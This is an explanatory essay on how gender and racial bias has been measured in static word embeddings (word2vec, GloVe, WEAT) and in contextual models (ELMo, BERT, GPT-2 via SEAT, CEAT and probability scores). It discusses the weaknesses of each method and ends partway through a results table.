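# Why bias was studied in static word embeddings first, and whether the findings hold for large language models

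## Static and contextual word representations, and how their bias is measured

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, so that a program can compare words by arithmetic. A static word embedding is a table that gives each word one fixed vector, regardless of the sentence it appears in. The best-known methods for making one are word2vec, GloVe and fastText. A contextual model, such as ELMo, BERT or GPT, computes a new vector for a word each time it appears, based on the sentence around it. Large language models are large contextual models that generate text and that people usually prompt to do a task.

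All of these systems learn from text that people wrote, and they absorb social stereotypes from it, such as that engineers are men and nurses are women. Much of the early research on this bias, from 2016 onwards, used static embeddings and produced the field's first tests and remedies. Contextual models have since replaced static embeddings in most uses. How much of the early work still applies depends on what changes when a word's vector varies with its sentence, and on what a bias score measures.

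### One vector per word

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, described the version of the skip-gram model that became the core of word2vec. Training runs through a large body of text one word at a time, and at each word the model has to predict the words that stand within a few places on either side. Every word $w$ has two vectors: an input vector $v_w$ for its turns as the centre word and an output vector $v'_w$ for its turns as a neighbour. The probability of a neighbour $o$ given the centre word $w$ is

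$$p(o \mid w) = \frac{\exp(v'_o \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{u} \exp(v'_u \cdot v_w)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors so that the neighbours that really occur become more probable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words or more the sum is too expensive, so Mikolov and colleagues used a shortcut, negative sampling. For each real neighbour the program draws a few random words (two to five are enough for a large data set) and trains the vectors to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. Each step nudges the centre word's vector towards the output vectors of its real neighbours and away from those of the random words. Words that keep similar company therefore end up with similar vectors.

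This procedure uses no explicit information about meaning, but the resulting vectors reflect relationships between word meanings. For example, subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a vector closer to "Paris" than to any other word. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

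Skip-gram has separate, unrelated entries for "engineer" and "engineers" in its table. fastText removes that limitation by building word vectors from smaller pieces. In *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (2016), Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues gave a vector to every run of three to six characters and made a word's vector the sum of the vectors of its pieces, plus one for the whole word. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists the three-character pieces of "where" as `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere` and `re>`, with angle brackets marking the start and end of the word. The brackets distinguish the piece `her` from the pronoun "her", which has its own entry, `<her>`. Because pieces recur across words, fastText can build a vector for a word that never occurred in its training text. It is still a static embedding, because "where" has the same pieces, and so the same vector,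 in every sentence.

A static embedding has one vector for every use of a word, and the more common uses influence that vector most. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) lists the nearest neighbours of "play" in GloVe, a static embedding built from counts of which words occur near each other. They include "game", "players", "football" and "multiplayer". The list mixes nouns and verbs, and sport dominates it. None of the neighbours suggests the theatre, although "play" certainly occurred in that sense too.

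### One vector per word in each sentence

Peters and colleagues built ELMo to avoid this problem. ELMo runs two recurrent networks over a sentence, one forwards and one backwards, and combines their internal states into a vector for each word. For "play" in a sentence about a baseball player's spectacular play on a ground ball, the nearest match came from another sentence about skill in a sport. When the sentence was about Olivia de Havilland signing up for a Broadway play, the nearest match came from one about actors and their roles. Adding ELMo's vectors to existing systems improved on the best results in all six language tasks tested, including question answering and sentiment analysis.

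Contextual models still use a static table. *Contextual Word Representations* (2019), a tutorial, explains that static vectors are essentially lookup tables, and that a contextual vector comes from such a table and a network that adapts each entry to its surroundings. In BERT and the GPT models, that network is a Transformer. The model first looks up each word, so "play" gets the same row of the input table in the baseball sentence and the Broadway one, and then adds information about the word's position. For each word, a layer computes a weight for every other word available to it, then adds a weighted sum of vectors derived from those words to the word's own vector. A small neural network transforms the result, and the next layer repeats the process with its own weights.

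When computing a word's vector, BERT uses context from both sides of the word, while GPT models use only the words before it. In the Broadway sentence, "Broadway" comes before "play", so both models can use it. In the baseball sentence, "grounder" comes after "play", so it can affect BERT's vector for "play" but not GPT's.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, took words that occur in at least five different sentences and compared each word's vectors across those sentences, layer by layer, in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The input layer, which involves no context, served as the baseline. In all three models, a word's vectors became less similar from layer to layer, and in GPT-2's last layer they depended almost entirely on the sentence. In every layer of every model, the best possible single vector for a word accounted on average for less than 5% of the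 variance in its contextual vectors.

Given that figure, we can't assume that a finding about static vectors carries over to contextual ones. The static part is still useful, though. Ethayarajh extracted one such summary vector per word from the contextual models, and these vectors beat GloVe and fastText on many standard tests of word meaning. Ethayarajh also found that contextual vectors occupy a narrow cone, which matters more for measuring bias. In GPT-2's last layer, the cone is so narrow that two random words have a cosine similarity of almost 1, so a cosine of 0.9, which would be remarkably high in word2vec, is no evidence there that two words are related.

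### A gender direction in the vector space

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a widely used 300-dimensional word2vec embedding trained on Google News. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and ranked occupations along the resulting direction. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" were near the "he" end.

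To see whether this ranking matched human stereotypes, Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten US crowd workers judge each occupation. The embedding's ranking and the workers' ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.51, which is moderate agreement. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. It is near 1 when items that score high on one measure also score high on the other, near 0 when the two show no such relation, and negative when items that score high on one tend to score low on the other. Spearman's version compares only the rankings, while Pearson's measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The news embedding and a GloVe embedding of web text agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.81, which makes it unlikely that the stereotypes came from one algorithm or from the habits of journalists.

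As a second check, the program generated analogies by looking for pairs of words that differ in the way "she" differs from "he", and crowd workers judged 150 of these pairs. At least half of the workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 pairs, about a fifth of the total, such as "nurse" and "surgeon" or "sewing" and "carpentry". The famous example in the paper's title is of this kind. At least half judged 72 pairs to be appropriate, such as "queen" and "king".

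A single pair like "she" and "he" carries quirks of its own; "man", for instance, is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took the differences of ten such pairs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction explained most of the variance, and they called it the gender direction, $g$. With it they defined the direct bias of an embedding as the average size of the gender component over a set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral:

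$$\text{DirectBias} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(\vec{w}, g)|$$

The full definition has an exponent that sets how strictly to count small components, which is 1 here. For 327 occupations the result was 0.08, which the team took as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component. Two random directions in 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so an average of 0.08 is weak evidence on its own. The stronger evidence for bias is which words lie at which end.

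A simple count of word pairs would associate nursing with men, because writers tend to mention what is unusual, and "male nurse" is therefore several times more common than "female nurse". The embedding nevertheless places "nurse" nearer to the female words, because its vector reflects all the contexts in which the word appears. Bias can also be indirect. "Receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", and the team calculated that the gender direction accounts for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

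Bolukbasi and colleagues also used the gender direction $g$ to reduce bias. Their method removes the component along $g$ from each neutral word's vector, then adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally far from both. They showed that this reduced the stereotypes in the embedding and left its performance on standard benchmarks largely intact. They also expected applications to benefit, but their example, a search engine that ranks John's web page above Mary's for a query about computer science students, was hypothetical.

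### The Word Embedding Association Test

Psychologists had been measuring such associations in people since the 1990s. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort words using two keys, with each key assigned to two categories. Most people respond faster when flower names share a key with pleasant words than when insect names do. The difference in speed is the measure of association.

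In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, carried the design over to embeddings, with cosine similarity in the place of reaction time. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, takes two equally large sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (say, two groups of occupations), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (say, male and female words). The association of one word $w$ with the attributes is the difference of two mean cosines:

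$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a}) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

The test statistic adds these associations up over $X$ and subtracts the total for $Y$:

$$S = \sum_{x \in X} s(x) - \sum_{y \in Y} s(y)$$

The effect size, which most later work reports as "the WEAT score", divides the difference of the two group means by the standard deviation over all the target words:

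$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y)}{\operatorname{std\,dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

To illustrate the arithmetic with an invented example, let $X$ contain "engineer" and "programmer", and let $Y$ contain "nurse" and "librarian". The attribute sets have one word each, "he" in $A$ and "she" in $B$.

| Word | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Association $s$ |
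| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| programmer | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| librarian | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The mean association is 0.125 for the first two words and −0.20 for the other two, a difference of 0.325. The sample standard deviation of the four associations (dividing by $n-1$) is about 0.193, so $d$ is 0.325 / 0.193, or about 1.68. An early draft by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, gave the highest possible value as 2.0. With only four words and the sample standard deviation, the maximum is about 1.73, only slightly above the example's value.

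A permutation test gives the p-value. It reassigns the target words to two equal groups in every possible way and calculates how often the statistic is at least as large as for the real assignment. Four words allow only six assignments. The real one gives the largest statistic, 0.65, so the p-value is one in six, far from significant despite the huge effect size. Several of the original tests used eight words in each group, which allows 12,870 assignments.

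Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, using word lists from the psychological studies. Later papers refer to the tests by the numbers below.

| Test | Target words | Attribute words | $d$ in people | $d$ in GloVe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | flowers / insects | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| 2 | instruments / weapons | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
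| 3 | European American / African American names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| 4 | same contrast, names from a hiring study | pleasant / unpleasant | none | 1.50 |
| 5 | as test 4 | shorter pleasant / unpleasant list | none | 1.28 |
| 6 | male / female names | career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| 7 | mathematics / arts | male / female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| 8 | science / arts | male / female | 1.47 | 1.24 |
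| 9 | mental / physical disease | temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| 10 | young / old people's names | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

All ten effects were statistically significant and in the expected direction. The names in tests 4 and 5 come from an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with identical résumés, and those with European American names drew 50% more invitations to interview. The early draft reports that every test also gave a significant effect in a word2vec embedding of news text. The two columns of effect sizes can't be compared directly, because the effect varies over people in the psychological studies and over words in WEAT. A 1.81 beside a 0.72 therefore does not mean that the bias in GloVe is stronger than the public's.

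Caliskan and colleagues also compared the gender association of 50 occupation words with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States, and found a correlation of 0.90. The embedding's "bias" here is largely accurate information about the labour market, and whether it does harm depends on what people build with it.

One known weakness of WEAT is that its effect size measures how cleanly two groups of words separate, but not which way either group leans or how strongly. In the worked example, adding 0.25 to all four associations makes "nurse" neutral and the other three words lean towards "he", yet the effect size is still 1.68. It is also 1.68 if the original associations are divided by ten, which almost removes the differences. Because one effect size cannot distinguish these patterns, *ML-EAT* (2024) proposes a test on several levels. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing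 Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and coauthors that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The early draft concedes that words with several meanings also cause trouble, because an embedding has all usages "lumped into a single vector". To handle names that are also ordinary words, such as "Will", the draft discarded the 20% of candidate names with the least name-like vectors.

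The test still became widely used. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) calls it the most popular measure of bias in word embeddings, and *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) extended it from words to sentences.

### Bias in a finished application

WEAT and the gender direction are intrinsic bias metrics, which researchers compute from the model itself, outside any application. These two use the model's vectors, while other intrinsic metrics use its word probabilities. An extrinsic bias metric measures how differently a finished application treats different groups. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) use two common extrinsic metrics, the gaps between groups in precision and in recall. Precision is the share of a system's positive decisions that are correct,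 and recall is the share of true cases that the system finds. If a hiring program overlooks a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men, its recall is lower for women, and the difference between the two recalls is the bias score. If a hate speech filter has lower precision for one group, a larger share of the messages it censors from that group are harmless.

The extrinsic test that matters most for research on embeddings is WinoBias, introduced by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Coreference resolution is the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. WinoBias has 3,160 sentences (*The Knowref Coreference Corpus*, 2018), which mention people by occupation and contain a pronoun. Katô and Miyao (2024) give this example in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word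 Embeddings*: "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The paired sentence has "she" instead of "he". In both, the pronoun refers to the physician, because the person with too many clients is the one who needs to hire. Only the version with "he" fits the stereotype of physicians as men, but a system without gender bias would do equally well on both.

The bias score is performance on the stereotypical sentences minus performance on the anti-stereotypical ones. If a system finds the right link in 80 of 100 sentences with the stereotypical pronoun and in 60 of 100 with the other, the recall gap is 20 points. Zhao and colleagues tested one system built on hand-written rules, one on many engineered features, and one neural network. The average gap was 21.1 points of F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Some WinoBias sentences are easier than the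 earlier physician example because their grammar alone settles who the pronoun refers to. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", the grammar shows that "him" is the physician, without any knowledge of either job.

### Three separate questions

Bolukbasi et al. and Caliskan et al. each found bias in static embeddings. The evidence is good, since it comes from several measures and more than one embedding, and includes human judgements for comparison. One embedding is enough to settle whether bias is present in the representation.

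Testing whether an intrinsic score predicts an application's bias requires many embeddings. Researchers must build an application on each one and check whether embeddings with higher WEAT scores yield applications with larger gaps. This is an across-model correlation, in which each data point is a whole model. The 0.90 correlation between occupation vectors and employment figures is a within-model correlation, in which each data point is one occupation in the same embedding, so it is not evidence about whether a more biased embedding makes a more biased application. Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to show that bias exists. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues write that its later use as a predictor came about through "a somewhat muddy logical journey".

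Reducing the intrinsic score may not reduce the application's bias, even if the two scores are correlated. They can rise and fall together because both reflect the same training text, without one causing the other. A coreference system, for example, learns from its own labelled examples as well as from the embedding, and it can pick up stereotypes there. Zhao and colleagues removed the gap on WinoBias, but they combined debiased embeddings with additional training sentences, so their result does not show how much the embeddings contributed. Work on debiasing embeddings depends on a causal link between the intrinsic score and the application's bias, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had confirmed one.

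## 2019 to 2020: bias found in the first contextual models, with less stable measurements

By 2020 several groups had found social stereotypes in contextual models, both in the models' vectors and in the text the models wrote. Measuring the bias was harder, because WEAT and the gender direction need one fixed vector per word, and different ways of supplying that vector gave different results. Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies (ELMo, BERT and the first GPT models), so the scores are now only of historical interest, but the problems with the methods remain.

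### Gender bias in ELMo

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, traced gender bias from ELMo's training text to its vectors and then to an application. The training text contains 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones. Male pronouns outnumber female ones even with stereotypically female occupations, by 81,000 to 36,000. The proportions still reflect the stereotype, since male pronouns occur about twice as often with stereotypically male occupations as with stereotypically female ones, while female pronouns occur slightly more often with the female ones.

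The team looked for gender in the vectors by taking 400 sentences with a gendered word, swapping its gender ("he" for "she", for example), and comparing each occupation word's vector before and after. The swap would not change the vector in a static embedding, but it did in ELMo. Principal component analysis of the differences gave two main directions, where static embeddings have one. The first seems to reflect the gender of the surrounding sentence, and the second the stereotype attached to the occupation. ELMo's vector for "engineer" can therefore combine the information that a particular engineer is a woman with a stereotype about engineers in general. Deleting a single gender direction, the remedy used for static embeddings, could remove that information and leave the stereotype in place.

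A classifier given only the occupation word's vector usually predicted the gender of the person in the sentence correctly, with 95.1% accuracy for men and 80.6% for women. Zhao and colleagues conclude that ELMo represents male gender more accurately, but the test had 62 sentences per gender, so the gap amounts to about nine sentences.

The application was coreference resolution, tested on WinoBias. On the sentences that require understanding the situation, a system with ELMo scored 79.1 points of F1 when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and 49.5 when it did not, a gap of 29.6 points. A similar system with GloVe alone had a gap of 26.6. On the easier sentences, where grammar determines the answer, the gap was smaller with ELMo (7.1 points) than with GloVe (13.5). The results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that ELMo's disparity is "nearly 30% higher" than GloVe's. ELMo's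 gap on the harder sentences is itself 29.6 points, only three points larger than GloVe's.

The team tried two ways to remove the gap. When they retrained the coreference system on its usual examples plus gender-swapped copies, the gap fell to 1.0 point, although ELMo itself had not changed. When they instead neutralised the vectors, by averaging those of each test sentence with those of its gender-swapped copy, the gap was still at least 11.1 points. So whether the bias in ELMo's vectors reached the coreference system depended heavily on the examples used to train that system.

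Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, asked whether ELMo was more or less biased than static embeddings. They reused measures designed for static embeddings and, where a measure needed one vector per word, drew a random sentence for each word and repeated the experiment ten times. On most measures ELMo looked better:

- The direct bias of profession words was 0.03, against 0.08 in word2vec.
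- When an algorithm sorted 1,000 strongly gendered words into two clusters, the clusters matched the words' gender 70.1% of the time, against 99.9% for the static embedding.
- A classifier predicted the gender of such words with 85.56% accuracy, against 88.88% and 98.25% for two static embeddings, one of them debiased.

The last measure gave the opposite result. For each profession, Basta and colleagues computed the share of its nearest neighbours that were stereotypically male or female, and correlated that share with the profession's original bias. The correlation was 0.89 in ELMo and 0.774 in the static embedding, so stereotyped professions clustered together more strongly in ELMo.

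Two of the favourable comparisons are weaker than they look. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 dimensions. Two random directions in a space that size have an average absolute cosine of about 0.025, roughly half the figure for word2vec's 300 dimensions, so some of the drop in direct bias would occur in any larger space. The 1,000 gendered words were chosen because they leaned furthest along the gender direction of a static embedding, so it is unsurprising that the static embedding separates them almost perfectly. Basta and colleagues saw a tendency towards less bias in contextual vectors but wrote that they could not draw a clear conclusion, which seems right.

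### Bias in generated text

Unlike static embeddings, language models generate text, which can be examined for bias without choosing a vector. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 ten sentence openings to complete, five about occupations (such as "worked as") and five about respect (such as "was known for"). They used each opening with six different subjects: a woman, a man, and a Black, White, gay or straight person. They collected 500 completions for each subject in each of the two contexts. In one pair of examples, GPT-2 wrote that the man worked as a car salesman and the woman as a prostitute.

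Ordinary sentiment analysis was a poor way to score the completions. Two popular tools rated a sentence about someone who "worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. Sheng and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called regard, which is positive if a sentence makes people think better of the person in it and negative if it makes them think worse. Annotators rated 360 sentences for both sentiment and regard, with the group's name hidden. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.95 for sentences about respect but only 0.70 for those about occupations, where the wording is often neutral but the job affects what readers think of the person. The team then trained a BERT classifier to score regard automatically, and it was right on nearly 80% of a test set of only 30 sentences.

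GPT-2's completions about Black people and gay people were more often negative than those about White and straight people, both in sentences about occupations and in sentences about respect. Completions about women were more often negative than those about men in the occupation sentences, but less often negative in the respect sentences. A single gender score for GPT-2 would have averaged these opposite effects and might have been near zero.

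Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) worked on a much larger scale in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had language models continue the first half 25 times. A continuation counted as toxic if Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scored it at 0.5 or higher. Depending on the model, 44% to 60% of harmless openings produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, as did 82% to 90% of toxic openings. GPT-3 did no better than the GPT-2 model in the study, though it had over a thousand times as many parameters. The figures for harmless and toxic openings were 50% and 87% for GPT-3, and 48% and 88% for GPT-2.

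These percentages are higher than the share of continuations that were toxic, because a prompt counts if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a figure of 50% would mean that just under 3% of continuations were toxic. Some of the toxicity probably comes from the training text, since the same classifier marked 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data as toxic. Further training on non-toxic text cut GPT-2's figure for harmless prompts from 48% to 23%, and the best method of steering the output word by word brought it to 17%.

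However, this test measures toxicity rather than bias between groups, so a model that insulted everyone equally would still score badly. The classifier is also biased. Gehman and colleagues note that such tools overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. Their study is good evidence that harmful content in training data can resurface in a model's output, but its results can't be compared with a WEAT score.

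### Many vectors for one word

To run WEAT on a contextual model, a researcher must first choose which vector will represent each word. The vector of a name such as "Latisha" depends on the sentence around it and on the layer. BERT and the GPT models also split less common words into pieces, so a single name can have several vectors in one layer, and the researcher has to use the first, the last or the average. The researcher can instead use a vector for the whole sentence, which might be the average over all its words, the vector of the last word, or the vector of the special marker BERT places at the start.

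Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, worked out how quickly the number of possible WEAT results grows. If each of the test's four word lists has five words and each word occurs in just two sentences, there are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, ways to pick one vector per word, and each can give a different effect size.

The choice would hardly matter if a word's vectors were all much alike. Ethayarajh's result, that the best single vector accounts on average for less than 5% of the variance, rules that out. The calculation puts all of a word's vectors from one layer into a matrix and finds its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, with the largest first. The share that one static vector can explain is then

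$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

In most layers of GPT-2, a single vector explains about 30% of the variation among a word's vectors in different contexts. But all of GPT-2's vectors point in roughly the same direction, so a single vector also explains a good deal of the variation among random words. After Ethayarajh subtracted that baseline, little of the 30% was left. In ELMo and BERT, the share was below 5% even without the correction.

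Ethayarajh found that the variety of sentences in which a word occurs drives the variation in its vectors. Words such as "the" and "of" have hardly any distinct meanings, yet their vectors vary more than those of almost any other word. If the models had instead kept one vector for each meaning of a word, researchers could have tested the meanings one at a time. The Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work uses the example of "mouse", which could have one vector for the rodent and another for the device.

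Bias may vary less from sentence to sentence than the vectors as a whole do. The 5% figure covers everything in a vector, and the part related to gender or race could be small but steady, so researchers had to test that separately.

### SEAT and the trouble with templates

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* introduced the first widely used adaptation of WEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). May and colleagues inserted WEAT's original test words into simple sentence templates designed to add as little meaning as possible, producing sentences such as "This is Katie" and "Adam is there". They then computed one vector per sentence and ran WEAT on those vectors. They applied SEAT to seven models, ranging from a simple average of GloVe vectors to ELMo, GPT and BERT.

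The newer models appeared to have much less bias. On the test that pairs male and female names with career and family, the averaged GloVe vectors had an effect size of 1.74, BERT 0.08 and ELMo −0.38. But the newer models also scored lower on a test of whether flowers are more closely associated with pleasant words than insects are. The averaged GloVe vectors had an effect size of 1.56 on that test, compared with 0.62 for BERT and 0.42 for ELMo. When the words were tested without a template, BERT scored 0.22 and ELMo −0.03, neither significant. If a test barely detects the association between flowers and pleasant words, a low score for racial or gender bias is weak evidence that a model lacks that bias.

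Other results were inconsistent. Tests 7 and 8 measure nearly the same bias, the association of men with mathematics or science and women with the arts. For the averaged GloVe vectors, both p-values were 0.00001. For BERT they were 0.00001 and 0.14, and for GPT 0.89 and 0.0001. May and colleagues also tested whether models treat women in professional jobs as less competent. In BERT, both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the wording. The effect size was −0.81 with single words, 0.39 with neutral templates, and 1.17 when the sentences described an engineer.

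May and colleagues concluded that SEAT can detect a bias but cannot rule one out, and that a bias it finds may not extend beyond the words and sentences in the test. They suspected that the templates were less neutral than they had hoped, or that cosine similarity is a poor measure of likeness in these models.

Some of the strange results came from a coding error. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran the experiments and found that the original program had retrieved character vectors for ELMo instead of word vectors. With the error corrected, ELMo's score on the career test rose from −0.38 to 1.38, and its score for flowers and insects rose from 0.42 to 1.18. ELMo therefore had clear stereotypes, though the published figures had suggested otherwise for three years. BERT's score on the career test also came out much higher, at 1.05. Husse and Spitz attributed their differences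 on BERT to cleaner templates and another version of the model, which again shows how much small decisions affect the measurements.

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but replaced the sentence vector with the vector of the test word. They argued that the rest of the sentence makes the comparison less clear and understates bias. Husse and Spitz later agreed that word vectors are the better choice because they gave larger and more significant effects. Word vectors are also closer to what WEAT was designed for.

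### Asking the model for probabilities

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, did without cosines altogether. BERT learns by filling in blanks, so they measured how likely it was to fill a blank with one word or another. For "programmer" the procedure has three steps:

1. Blank out the first word of "He is a programmer" and record the probability that BERT gives to "he". Call it $p_{\text{target}}$.
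2. Blank out "programmer" as well, and record the probability of "he" again. Call it $p_{\text{prior}}$. It reflects how much BERT favours "he" in such a sentence before it knows the job.
3. Compute $\log(p_{\text{target}} / p_{\text{prior}})$. Do the same for "she" and subtract.

Suppose BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.10 when the job is visible, and 0.40 and 0.20 when the job is masked. "He" is then six times as likely as "she" before "is a programmer", but twice as likely when the job is masked. Dividing six by two shows that the word "programmer" triples the ratio, and the bias score is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10.

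Kurita and colleagues compared this score with WEAT on five of the original tests. Using WEAT, they found no significant bias in BERT, not even for flowers and insects, while the new score gave significant effects of 0.85 to 1.13 on all five. They also connected the score to errors in an application, though only through a correlation of 0.207 across sentences within one model.

The comparison was not quite direct, because Kurita and colleagues changed the word lists as well as the score. Many names from the original lists made the templates ungrammatical or were missing from BERT's vocabulary, so the researchers replaced them with a few common words, such as "he", "she", "men" and "women". When Husse and Spitz repeated the experiment with similarly simplified lists, the effects for flowers and for careers were no longer significant. With the full lists, the effect for flowers fell almost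 to zero, at 0.09.

The second step may also fail to remove all of BERT's general preference for "he". The score linked 88.5% of the job titles in a sample of well-paid posts to men, but it also linked 80.0% of positive character traits and 78.9% of negative ones to men. That pattern looks more like a leftover preference for the male pronoun than a stereotype. The method also relies on filling blanks in the middle of a sentence, so it does not transfer easily to GPT models, which predict only the next word.

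### Bias as a distribution over contexts

Guo and Caliskan (Caliskan had led the work on WEAT) took the variation between sentences as the thing to measure. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test, or CEAT, uses real sentences, drawn from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014. For every test word the program picks one sentence at random and takes the word's vector from it, and it then computes an ordinary WEAT effect size. It repeats this 10,000 times. The result is a whole distribution of effect sizes $d_1, \ldots, d_N$, which the researchers summarise as a weighted mean:

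$$\text{combined effect} = \frac{\sum_i v_i\, d_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

Medical researchers use the same formula to pool the results of separate trials. The weight $v_i$ is the inverse of the variance, which combines the uncertainty within sample $i$ and the variation between samples. A study with templates samples only a few scores from the distribution, and Guo and Caliskan showed that Tan and Celis's scores fall within it. Careful researchers could therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions.

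All the pooled effects were significant, but some were in the opposite direction to the stereotype. The strongest biases concerned people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, such as African American women. ELMo had the most bias overall, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. On a test of stereotypes about Mexican American women, the pooled effect was 1.51 in ELMo and −0.32 in GPT-2.

Guo and Caliskan noticed that bias was lower in models whose vectors depend more on context. Context may dilute stereotypes, but the way the effect size is calculated could also explain the result. WEAT divides by the spread among the words, and random sentences increase that spread, so a more contextual model would score lower even if its average associations were just as strong. The choice of layers may add to the effect, since the ELMo vectors were sums over all layers, while those of the other models came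 from the top layer, where context matters most.

Significance tests help little in interpreting CEAT, because the researcher chooses the number of samples, and with 10,000 of them almost any effect is statistically significant. In Husse and Spitz's rerun, even a combined effect of −0.02 in GPT-2 was significant. The method is fairly repeatable, as most of their scores were close to the originals, but individual scores can still be fragile. In a test of stereotypes about African American women in GPT-2, the effect changed from −0.19 to 0.48, apparently because Husse and Spitz kept compound words such as "fried-chicken" whole, while Guo and Caliskan had shortened them to "chicken".

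Their reruns also allow a comparison of all four methods on BERT, beside the original WEAT scores for GloVe.

| Test | WEAT on GloVe | SEAT, sentence vectors | SEAT, word vectors | CEAT | Log probability, full lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: flowers / insects, pleasantness | 1.50 | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 3: European / African American names, pleasantness | 1.41 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
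| 6: male / female names, career and family | 1.81 | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Every number is positive, so all the methods indicate that BERT has absorbed these associations. But the strength of each association, and even their ranking, depends on the method. The career stereotype is the strongest of the three by two methods and the weakest by another. Across eight tests on BERT, scores from sentence vectors and word vectors had a correlation of −0.44, although both methods use the same words and templates. For ELMo the correlation was 0.84. Husse and Spitz thought the field had fewer problems than it had seemed to, because correcting the errors removed many contradictions. Even so, these figures don't show which of two biases in BERT is larger.

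### Turning a contextual model back into a table

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, converted contextual models into static embeddings instead of adapting the static methods to the models. For each word, they collected many sentences containing it, averaged the vectors of the word's pieces within each sentence, and then averaged over the sentences. They did this for nine versions of five models. The static embeddings made from BERT matched human judgements of word similarity better than word2vec and GloVe did on most benchmarks, and they improved as the number of sentences grew. Averaging evidently preserves much of what a model has learned about a word.

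With static tables in hand, the team could apply existing bias measures directly. They tried several, for gender, race and religion, and in every layer. Three of the measures for gender, applied to a list of professions, gave these results:

| Embedding | Size of the gender component | Difference between cosines with male and female words | Average cosine with male and female words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
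| word2vec | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.240 |
| GloVe | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.196 |
| BERT | 0.074 | 0.031 | 0.319 |
| GPT-2 | 0.493 | 0.018 | 0.646 |
| RoBERTa | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.855 |

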